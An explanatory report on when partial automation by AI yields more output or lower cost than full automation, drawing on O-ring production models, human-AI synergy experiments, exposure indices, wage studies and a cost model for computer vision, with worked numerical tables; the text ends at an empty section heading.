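# Partial and full automation: when AI that does part of a task achieves more than AI that does all of it

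## What is partial automation, and what is it compared with?

In partial automation, also called semi-automation, a machine does part of a task and a person does the rest. In full automation, the machine does the whole task, and nobody checks the result before it is used. Offices now face a choice between the two because artificial intelligence (AI) can research, write, program and analyse. AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction, can complete a whole task.

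Managers have mostly asked which tasks AI should do in people's place (automation) and which it should help people do (augmentation). In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (October 2026), Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan think this framing made sense while AI mainly helped with individual tasks. It fits agents less well, since an agent may do most of a workflow while a person supervises. Whether that person still adds anything depends partly on how one measures the contribution.

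### Jobs, tasks and steps

A job is everything an employer pays one person to do. A task is a piece of work within the job that ends in a usable result, and a step is a part of a task. For a company lawyer, producing a signed supply contract is one task, and its steps include researching the law, drafting the text, checking it and negotiating with the supplier.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. It also counts 73,308 smaller activities within those tasks, a little under four per task. An AI that takes over one whole task therefore leaves most of a typical job unchanged.

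Economists define "task" differently. In the standard models, a task is the smallest unit of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls that unit a "step" and uses "task" for a block of steps that a firm gives a worker to complete together. A "fully automated task" in a standard model may therefore be only one step of a larger task, such as the research step of the lawyer's contract.

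Partial automation can divide work by step or by case. In a division by step, the AI researches and drafts every contract, and the lawyer checks and negotiates it. This needs a good handover, because the lawyer has to defend text she did not write when she negotiates. In a division by case, the AI handles routine contracts from beginning to end, and the lawyer takes the unusual ones. This needs good sorting, because an unusual contract that looks routine will never reach her. Dividing by case fully automates each routine contract but only part of the company's contract work, so it matters whether a claim is about a single contract or the work as a whole.

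Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist to show how finely work can be divided between a person and an AI. The work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. The person does the first and last steps. The AI does the middle three in response to a single request, and the person checks only the draft report. Because nobody checks the output of the data and analysis steps, Demirer and colleagues count them as automated. They count the drafting step as augmented.

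Partial automation includes cases where a person only reads and approves the finished report. The term therefore covers both a lawyer who has AI look up one clause and an agent that does everything except sign. We can learn little about one of these cases from evidence about the other.

### Automation as a scale

Engineers dealt with this breadth long before economists did, and treated automation as a matter of degree. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea machines, from a person doing everything to a machine doing the whole task without direction. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could work unsupervised at those depths, so the practical options were in the middle of the scale. For instance, an operator could place a mechanical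 arm on a nut and let the computer turn and pull until the nut came off.

The habit of assigning a whole task to either the person or the machine persisted. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) described this as the traditional approach. They examined intermediate levels of automation, which other researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what a system was doing.

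On a single scale, though, two systems at the same level can leave a person with quite different work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A contract system might collect every earlier agreement with a supplier and compare the clauses without help, leave the lawyer to decide which clause to concede, and then send out the agreed text. Its level of automation would be low for selecting a decision and high for the other three functions. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine.

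Li and colleagues model the degree of automation as a quantity that a firm chooses, from none of a task to all of it. Economists had long treated a task as either automated or not.

A recent scale measures the human side. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, call it the Human Agency Scale and give it five levels:

- H1: the AI agent handles the task on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
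- H3: agent and person form an equal partnership and outperform either alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The right level depends on the task, so a higher level is not inherently better. To find out what levels people want, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations, and 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks based on what AI could do at the time.

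In 47 of the 104 occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and on the remaining quarter or so, workers wanted to hand over more than the experts thought feasible.

When the survey asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task for them completely, they leaned towards yes on 46.1% of tasks, even after it had prompted them to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. In 69% of the favourable answers, workers gave freeing time for higher-value work as a reason. Workers in arts, design and media leaned towards yes on only 17.1% of tasks.

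These figures measure opinion. H3 is defined as the partners doing better together than either does alone, but the workers did not assess whether that was true. They were asked how much collaboration a task would need to go well, and "moderate" counted as H3. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and they were rating the systems of early 2025. Even with those systems, they put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

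### What counts as doing better

People who call partial automation more powerful may be comparing it with a person working alone or with AI working alone, or they may be comparing the costs of getting one acceptable result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the usual terms for success in the first two comparisons. Human augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that the pair performs better than either alone. Augmentation here is a result, but Demirer and colleagues use the word for a way of doing a step, so a step can be "augmented" in their sense without anyone performing better.

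Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Participants had to identify fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds, either unaided or with an AI's prediction. The design, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
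| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, which is augmentation. It is not synergy, because the AI alone scored four points higher than people using it. A company that only compared its staff's results with and without the tool would see the improvement but miss that the AI scored higher without the staff. On the bird images, people and the AI together scored higher than either did alone.

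Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. This could explain the pattern, but the experiment did not isolate it. Participants saw the AI's answer with every item, so the results apply more to people who take advice from AI than to a firm that divides the items between people and AI. Across a newer set of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, similarly found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

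Synergy is the right test when an employer can choose any of the three arrangements, because without synergy it could do as well or better by using the human or the AI alone. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a decision to AI, the right test is augmentation, which compares the combination only with the human alone.

Neither test accounts for price. A pair that scores 90% where the AI alone scores 73% may still not be worth the extra money if errors cost little and the person is expensive. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) instead compares the expected cost of obtaining one correct solution. If an AI costs $2 an attempt and succeeds one time in four, a correct solution costs $8 on average. If the AI never succeeds, the cost is infinite, so the paper includes a human expert among the options and takes the cheapest.

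This arithmetic assumes that somebody can recognise a correct solution at no cost. For the lawyer's contract, recognising one takes a lawyer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study by OpenAI of realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations, put numbers on that. In the 220 tasks they analysed, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, at $86. They then supposed that an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result falls short. The expected time is

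M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the AI's working time, R the review time, H the expert's own time for the task and w the share of attempts that pass. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model of 2025, was some 90 times faster than the expert and 474 times cheaper if nobody looked at its output. Graders preferred its work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons. Put into the formula, that gives about 5 minutes for the AI, 109 for the review and 246 for the work that the expert has to redo, or 360 minutes in all. The 90-fold gain in speed shrinks to 1.12-fold, and the 474-fold saving in cost to 1.18-fold. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, trying the AI first made the job slower than never using it.

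The calculation understates the AI's usefulness by assuming that all work graders did not prefer to the expert's needs rework, although graders most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes that reviewers miss, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. Later models that pass more often will reduce the 246 minutes of rework, but the 109 minutes of review will fall only if checking gets faster or someone decides to skip it.

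Skipping the check on an AI's draft always looks better if only the time spent on the task is counted. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who have AI draft the same brief, which would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures against the sources, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six minutes, with both errors still in it. Lijo proposes comparing such cases by a break-even point for errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes, on average, to fix later. By this measure, full automation can be the better choice for a product description and the worse one for a supply contract, even with the same AI and the same error rate.

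### Output, wages and control

All three comparisons are about results, and an arrangement that produces better results may do nothing for the people working in it. Li and colleagues summarise work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which wages and employment move in opposite directions. When automation removes the less expert parts of an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, but fewer people do it. If it removes the expert parts instead, pay falls and more people can do the job. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that automates a long run of steps and hires one person, possibly less skilled than before, to check the output. Output per worker might well rise while the wage fell, and the task would still count as partly automated.

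Human control is another goal, separate from accuracy. A website might keep people in charge of removing suspected fake reviews so that a hotel owner has someone to appeal to. The chance to appeal can justify that decision even if people get four more cases in a hundred wrong than the AI would alone.

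## Why can automating some steps raise output more than automating all of them?

When a machine takes over some steps of a task, the person who used to do them can spend the freed time on the remaining steps. Full automation leaves no steps to spend it on. Partial automation therefore produces more output if the person's extra attention to the remaining steps adds more than the machine would by doing those steps. How much that attention can add depends on how the steps combine into a result.

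### O-ring production

The usual model of steps that depend on one another comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer also gives the example of a garment that sells at half price because it has slight flaws.

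In O-ring production, each step has a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that it keeps, on average, after somebody has done that step. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the step perfectly 95 times out of 100 and ruin the product the other five times, or might take 5% off its value every time. Kremer assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent, so the qualities multiply. With n steps,

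share of full value kept = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Ten steps at 0.95 each leave 60% of the value, and ten at 0.99 leave 90%.

Because the qualities multiply, the steps are complements, meaning that improving one is worth more when the others are done well. Raising one step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 7% of full value if the three other steps are each at 0.9, but only about 1% if they are each at 0.5. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries earn more at major law firms than at local ones. A firm with excellent lawyers loses more from a secretary's mistake, so it will pay more for a careful secretary.

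The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015. When automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, he wrote, "this increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

### What the worker does with the freed time

Autor's point holds even if people do the remaining steps exactly as before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people will probably do them better, because they have more time for each. Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, go through the model's algebra. A worker has h hours to divide among n steps. (Gans and Goldfarb call the steps tasks and the whole a job, but the mathematics is the same.) A manual step has a quality of a times the hours that the worker spends on it. For a price r, the firm can rent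 a machine that does one step at a fixed quality θ, and the worker then spends no time on that step. All the steps are alike, so the worker does best to divide the hours equally among the manual ones. With k steps automated,

output = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Automating a step replaces the worker's quality on that step with the machine's, which may be lower. It also raises the quality of every step the worker still does. Gans and Goldfarb call this second effect the "focus" mechanism.

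The following example uses this report's own numbers. A task has four steps, and the quality of a manual step is four times the share of the worker's time spent on it. A worker who does all four steps spends a quarter of the time on each, so each step's quality is 1 and output is 1. Quality can rise above 1 if the worker spends more time on a step. The machine does any step at a quality of 0.9, slightly worse than the worker did.

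| Steps automated | Quality of each manual step | Output | Value of a little more of the worker's time (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.33 | 0.9 × 1.33³ = 2.13 | 1.60 |
| Two | 2 | 0.9² × 2² = 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Three | 4 | 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92 | 0.73 |
| Four | – | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | 0 |

Output more than triples with two steps automated. With all four automated it is lower than it was before the firm had any machines.

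Full automation beats automating three steps only if the machine's quality exceeds 4, the quality the worker reaches on the last step by spending all their time on it. To beat a worker who does all four steps, the machine only needs a quality above 1. A firm that tests an AI against its staff as they work today is therefore using an easier standard than if it tested the AI against staff who had handed over the other steps and could concentrate on one.

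The example illustrates the three results that Gans and Goldfarb draw from the model. First, the gain from automating a step depends on which other steps the firm has automated. Automating the first step raises output if the machine's quality is above 0.42, so a machine less than half as good as the worker can be enough. The threshold is 0.59 for the second step, 1 for the third and 4 for the fourth. It rises because the worker would otherwise have done each successive step better, not because the steps themselves differ.

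Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, finds that tasks can be linked for a reason unrelated to quality: workers know better than the firm which tasks they prefer. When this gap in knowledge is small, automating one task makes the others cheaper to complete, but when it is large, tasks can become complements.

The second result is that firms may automate several steps at once, even if machines improve gradually. Suppose that a firm produces 1 unit of output without automation, and that renting a machine takes 1.4 units per step. At a machine quality of 0.97, the firm keeps 0.90 after rent if it automates one step and 0.96 if it automates two, so it automates none. At 0.98, one step still leaves only 0.92, but two leave 1.04, so the firm goes straight from automating nothing to automating two steps. The second machine raises output more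 than the first because it frees a third of the worker's time for the two remaining steps, while the first frees only a quarter for three. Demirer and colleagues also find that firms automate several steps at once, but in their model this happens because the steps are next to each other in the workflow.

Third, labour income can rise under partial automation. One per cent more of the worker's time raises the quality of every manual step by 1%, and output by about 1% for each such step. The last column of the table shows the value of that extra time. It rises by 62% once the firm has automated two steps, because the worker's care now affects a much larger output, but falls below its starting level once the firm automates a third. If pay followed the value of the worker's time, automating the first two steps would raise the worker's income and automating the third would lower it. Gans adds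 in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once the firm can credibly threaten to automate everything, because the threat strengthens the firm's bargaining position even while the worker's contribution is growing.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

*Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) reports a field experiment that gives some support to the focus mechanism. In four branches of a Singapore supermarket chain, cashiers rotated between ordinary counters, where they scanned goods and took payment, and counters where customers paid at a machine. Removing payment from a cashier's work speeds up the queue anyway, so Gong and Png compared only scanning speed. Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when they did not handle payment, and the slower cashiers improved most. At the ordinary counters, scanning 1% faster was associated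 with taking about 0.66% longer to handle payment, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same effort.

This is good evidence that relieving people of one step can improve their work on another. The experiment could not separate the effect of the machine from the effect of specialising, and having a second employee take the money might have helped as much. Customers may also have behaved differently at the two kinds of counter. The gain is also far smaller than those in the four-step example, where a worker with twice the time does a step twice as well.

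In most kinds of work, extra time helps less than this. A lawyer probably finds fewer problems in the second hour spent on a clause than in the first. The next table keeps the machine at 0.9 and changes only how much extra time improves the worker's quality.

| Effect of time on manual quality | One step automated | Two | Three | Four | Machine quality at which full automation is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
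| Twice the time doubles quality | 2.13 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.66 | above 4 |
| Twice the time raises quality by 41% | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 0.66 | above 2 |
| More time makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | above 1 |

In the middle row, quality grows with the square root of time. Partial automation still gives the most output, but the best gain falls from 224% to 62%. In the bottom row, there is no gain from focus, and each new machine only replaces the worker with something slightly worse. This argument for partial automation is therefore weak for steps that people already do as well as they can in the time they have.

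Quality may also have a ceiling. In Kremer's version, q cannot exceed 1 because a product cannot keep more than its full value. Suppose a worker does each of four steps at a quality of 0.8 when doing all of them, but does three perfectly when a machine does the fourth. The product keeps 41% of its value if the worker does every step, 90% if a machine with a quality of 0.9 does one step, and 66% if the machine does all four. With a machine quality of 0.99, the product keeps 99% of its value under partial automation and 96% under full automation. As machines approach perfection, the worker's extra care adds only a few per cent of the product's value, which may be less than the worker's wage.

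In both tables, the machine is also equally good at every step, which makes full automation look better than it often would. If the machine did three steps at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.3, automating all four would give an output of only 0.22, while keeping the worker on the fourth would give 2.92. If quality can't exceed 1, a step at 0.3 is a bottleneck that limits the result to at most 30% of full value, however well the other steps are done.

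The order of the steps can also matter. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it. The most skilled people should then do the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the work was acceptable. A firm therefore has some reason to automate the early steps of a task first, provided that the person doing the last steps can recognise bad work.

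A more serious problem for the argument is that the worker can only be in one place, while the firm can rent as many machines as it likes. In the example, five fully automated runs at 0.66 produce 3.28, slightly more than one worker produces with two machines. If the firm can sell output by the unit, it should compare costs, and full automation is cheaper per unit once the worker's wage exceeds about 18 times the rent of a machine for one step. AI can easily exceed that ratio. In the OpenAI study of professional tasks, an expert cost 474 times as much as GPT-5 if nobody checked the model's work. Making a machine more accurate also costs money, but the firm in the example could leave the quality at 0.9 and make more units.

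Full automation that lowers quality can still raise output more than partial automation if the extra quantity makes up for the loss. Kremer assumes that it does not within a single product, since two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. A shop with five times as many products can use five times as many passable descriptions. But a company negotiating with one supplier needs one sound contract, and five flawed ones are no substitute. The O-ring case for partial automation is strongest for work like the contract, where more output cannot make up for flaws.

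### Why counting exposed tasks can mislead

Many forecasts of job losses start from an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a widely cited 2023 estimate, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took. Imas and a co-author point out that people often misread "80% exposed" as meaning that 80% of the job will disappear.

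Adding up exposed tasks makes sense if each one contributes separately to the result, but when their qualities multiply, the total can rise even as the worker's time becomes more valuable. In the four-step example, automating two steps makes the job 50% exposed and the worker's time 62% more valuable. At 75% exposure, the worker's time is 27% less valuable than at the start. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

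The same indices can make other jobs look safer than they are. Imas and a co-author compare a management consultant, whose many tasks are highly exposed, with a long-haul truck driver, who has one central task. A firm that automates the consultant's data analysis still employs the consultant, but if it automates the driving, it no longer needs the driver. Because a firm saves the whole wage only when it automates the last task, it has more reason to invest in automating a task if nothing else in the job needs a person.

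Employment also depends on demand. Ten workers in the example make 10 units by hand and 32 with two steps automated. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, the firm may hire more people, but if customers still want only 10 units, it needs only four workers, however valuable each has become. Gans treats exposure as a guide to where to look. A forecast also needs to consider demand, the expertise that the remaining work requires and how firms will reorganize the job, for example by splitting a radiologist's remaining work between a clinician who consults and a specialist who monitors the AI.

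In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested part of this on US data from 2010 to 2023. They used CVs to identify the AI applications firms were building, and matched those applications to the tasks of each occupation. For each occupation in each firm, they then calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few of them. For example, a customer-service chatbot affects most of a service agent's tasks, while a tool that files expense reports affects one small task and frees time for the others. In their model, workers move their effort towards the tasks that AI has not improved, with diminishing returns.

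Firms that adopt AI differ from those that do not, so Hampole and colleagues estimated its effects using differences in the supply of AI graduates from the universities where each firm had historically recruited. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. Two jobs with the same average exposure can therefore fare quite differently. But average exposure had about twice as large an effect as concentration, so it was still quite informative on its own.

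Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset this relative decline. These results are consistent with people putting freed time to good use, but they concern employment and do not directly show that anyone's work improved. They only compare jobs with each other, so they do not show whether AI raised or lowered employment overall, and they mostly predate generative AI.

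In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed records from the largest US payroll software provider. They found that after generative AI spread, employment fell by 13% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, even after controlling for shocks to individual firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. Exposure scores identified a group whose employment fell, but an occupation's average would have hidden the difference between its beginners and its experienced workers.

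### Who gains from partial automation

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, there is one kind of worker and all steps are equally hard. In real occupations, some tasks need years of training and others need almost none. This difference explains the finding that losing the easier tasks raises an occupation's pay and shrinks its workforce, while losing the harder ones does the opposite. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, derive this finding from the assumption that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the remaining tasks, so only people who can do the hardest one qualify.

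Computers took over routine work from two kinds of clerk between 1980 and 2018, with opposite results:

| US occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Automation took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them the problem-solving. It also took over tasks such as computing prices from inventory clerks, who still did the counting, stocking and weighing. Both occupations were only partly automated, and both would have counted as exposed to automation under a measure of routine work.

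Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, and rated each task's expertise by its vocabulary, treating rare, field-specific words as signs of expertise. In 2018, these ratings alone accounted for about half the variation in pay between occupations, but they work badly for executives, whose task descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

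The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that lost tasks shrank regardless of the expertise involved. Autor and Thompson also accept that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they argue that the contrast between the two occupations is essential to anticipating AI's effects.

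AI could raise a legal department's output by taking over either the company lawyer's routine searching or the judgement about which clause to concede. Automating the searching would tend to make good lawyers scarcer and better paid, while automating the judgement would open the job to people with less training and lower its pay.

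## When is it cheaper to stop short of full automation?

In the O-ring examples, the machine's quality and rent were fixed. In practice, a firm can often pay more for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes and leaves its staff less to do. Li and colleagues model automation as such a purchase. In their model, the firm saves wages on the time that AI frees, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's model workers use that time to do the rest of the task better. The firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the combined cost of wages and AI.

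### The cost of a partly automated task

Doing a task with AI costs

total cost = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a, Y).

- W is the wage bill for doing the whole task by hand.
- δ is the share of the working time that AI could technically take over. A computer vision system can check a truck's oil level, for example, but the driver still has to listen to the engine.
- r(a) is the fraction of that automatable time that a system with accuracy a actually saves.
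- κ(a, Y) is the cost of building the system and using it for Y decisions.

Higher accuracy reduces wages through r and raises the cost of the AI through κ. Li and colleagues count a task as fully automated when r reaches 1, even if δ is below 1 and people still do the rest of the task.

This example uses the report's own illustrative numbers. A task costs $100,000 in wages, and AI could take over 60% of it. Three available systems save 80%, 95% and 100% of the wages for that part.

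| Automatable work saved | Wages still paid | Price of the system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 10 share the system | Total per firm if 100 share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | – | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $52,000 | $15,000 | $67,000 | $53,500 | $52,150 |
| 95% | $43,000 | $40,000 | $83,000 | $47,000 | $43,400 |
| 100% | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 | $49,000 | $40,900 |

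A firm on its own does best with the 80% system. Going from 80% to 95% would cost it another $25,000 and save $9,000 in wages. Going from 95% to 100% would cost another $50,000 and save $3,000, making its total cost higher than with no AI.

Sharing a system changes which one is cheapest, because each firm still saves the full wages but pays only part of the price. The 95% system becomes the cheapest once three firms share it, and the 100% system once 17 do. This assumes that an extra user adds nothing to the cost.

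### How accuracy becomes saved labour

An AI that is right 90% of the time does not necessarily save 90% of the work. Li and colleagues convert accuracy into work saved using entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about the answer. Suppose a photograph of a machine part shows one of eight equally likely defects. An inspector who rules out half the possibilities with each decision needs three decisions to identify it. If an AI narrows the eight down to two, the inspector needs only one decision, so the AI has saved two thirds of the work, even though it would be right only half the time if it had to name a single defect.

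In general,

r = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the AI) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty allowed at the end),

up to a maximum of 1. The last term is there because workers also make mistakes, and the AI only has to match their usual error rate.

The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Psychologists found in the 1950s that reaction times in simple choices rise linearly with entropy, and later work found similar patterns in reading, but those tasks are very short. An inspector may also be unwilling to start from the AI's shortlist. If she checks for all eight defects to be safe, the AI saves her no time. The cost equation has no separate term for this checking.

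The formula also works only when the possible answers can be listed, as with defects or diagnoses. The possible drafts of a supply contract can't be listed, so it is harder to say how much of the lawyer's work an AI has done by writing one.

### Why the last gains in accuracy cost the most

AI systems improve predictably as developers give them more data, more training and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but each addition helps less than the one before. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Li and colleagues use the form

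remaining uncertainty ∝ α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G,

where D is the amount of data, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants, and here the exponent a is one of them, not the accuracy. To estimate them, Li and colleagues took a vision model that had already learned to recognise images in general, and trained it further in 80 set-ups that varied the data, the model's size and the number of categories. For a task with two categories, b was about 0.4. At that value, halving the uncertainty due to too little training takes nearly six times as many training steps, and halving it again takes 32 times as many as at the start.

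Two of their scenarios show how this affects the labour saved. The larger one has four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size, so training takes about 100 times as much computing. The share of labour saved rises from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on a task with 500. The extra computing is therefore hard to justify for the simple task, where little work was left to save, but possibly worthwhile for the hard one.

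In the model, each equal reduction in uncertainty saves the same amount in wages but costs more than the one before. If the next reduction would cost more than it saves before the AI reaches the workers' standard, the firm stops there and people do the rest. If that never happens, AI takes over the whole automatable part. If the total savings never cover the total cost, the firm doesn't use AI.

Something similar seems to hold beyond vision. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares how the scores of AI agents and people rise with spending. It judges that agents' scores level off sooner than people's on most tasks today, although this could change. Where they do, it makes sense to buy the first part of the result from the AI and the last part from a person.

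### What Li and colleagues found for computer vision

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage. They surveyed 3,778 people about such tasks in 263 occupations, asking how often workers make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindly would. The respondents were members of an online survey panel who said they knew the occupation, though the paper describes them as domain experts. GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involves, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

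When each firm has to build its own systems, AI is worth using for only 10.8% of the pay for automatable vision work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation of the vision part for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms, most of which are small, would automate nothing.

The main obstacle for small firms is the cost of engineering. Li and colleagues estimate that a system costs $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain, or about $3.5 million over five years. To recover that, a firm needs to save around $800,000 a year in wages. Airport screeners spend about 3% of their time inspecting carry-on bags by X-ray. For a task of that size, an employer paying $100,000 per worker would need more than 250 workers to cover the engineering cost alone.

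This engineering cost is the same at every level of accuracy, so it affects whether a firm automates but not how much. The extent of automation depends on the cost of data and computing. Li and colleagues assume that eight people label each image, and that the firm collects a new dataset and retrains the system six times a year.

If all the firms in an industry group share a system, the share of pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares it, the share is 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points from full automation of the vision part. Even then, computer vision would replace less than 4% of all US pay, because most work does not consist of visual tasks.

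Even when an industry shares its AI systems, the number of categories a task involves affects whether full automation is worthwhile. With shared systems, nearly all of airport screeners' automatable work is worth automating completely, because each decision involves at most 15 categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two vision tasks that require distinguishing about 250 species or other categories. AI would save slightly less than half of that time, all through partial automation.

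### Is partial automation a long-run outcome?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the rational choice in the long run as well as during a transition. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, quotes co-author Martin Fleming as saying that partial automation is "pervasive" and full automation is limited to a fairly small number of tasks. His description matches their results for firms that build their own systems but contradicts their results for a shared system, where partial automation accounts for less than 4 of the 99.6 points.

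The long-run claim therefore depends on how widely firms will share AI, and the general models of 2026 look much more like the shared case. A developer trains a model once and sells it to millions of users, who don't have to label images or retrain anything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell AI in this way. They reply that comparable services for particular industries are not yet generally available, and that many tasks need more accuracy than a general model provides, so the firm still has to pay for further training. This reply has become weaker as general models have improved, because fewer tasks now need extra training.

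A seller could also keep the benefit of sharing for itself by charging almost as much as the customer saves, but competition limits this. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. So a developer can charge a high price for a capability that only it offers, but perhaps not for long.

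Each firm has to bear some costs itself, however many others use the same model. In the $100,000 example, the last five points of automation save $3,000. If a firm has to spend more than that to connect the AI to its own records or handle its own unusual cases, the 95% system remains the cheapest even if the AI itself is free. Neil Thompson, who also co-wrote the paper, makes a related point in Krass's article, where he calls getting AI into the workplace a "last mile problem". If these costs were the main reason for stopping short, partial automation could last a long time, but the scaling laws would not explain why, because they do not describe the cost of fitting AI into each firm.

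The cost of running a model also recurs for each user. Li and colleagues treat it as small, which is reasonable for a system that classifies pictures, but it can be large for an agent that works through a long task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that serving more users spreads the cost of training but not the cost of running the model.

The model also leaves out any benefit from work that is better than a person's. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that the cost of accuracy rises so quickly that a firm will nearly always have automated a task with a system as good as a worker before a better one is worth building. The argument works for a firm that pays for each improvement itself, but a firm that rents a general AI model gets whatever accuracy the developer has reached, which may be well above its workers' on one task and well below on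 another. Where it is above, full automation has a benefit that the equation doesn't count.

Finally, the model holds wages, output and the set of tasks fixed. Relaxing these assumptions can favour either more or less automation. If automation lowers prices and customers buy more, the cost of a system is spread over more units, so a more accurate one becomes worthwhile. If automation lowers wages, keeping people becomes cheaper. And if firms invent new tasks for the people they have freed, the model leaves out the value of those tasks.

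### How fast AI is getting cheaper

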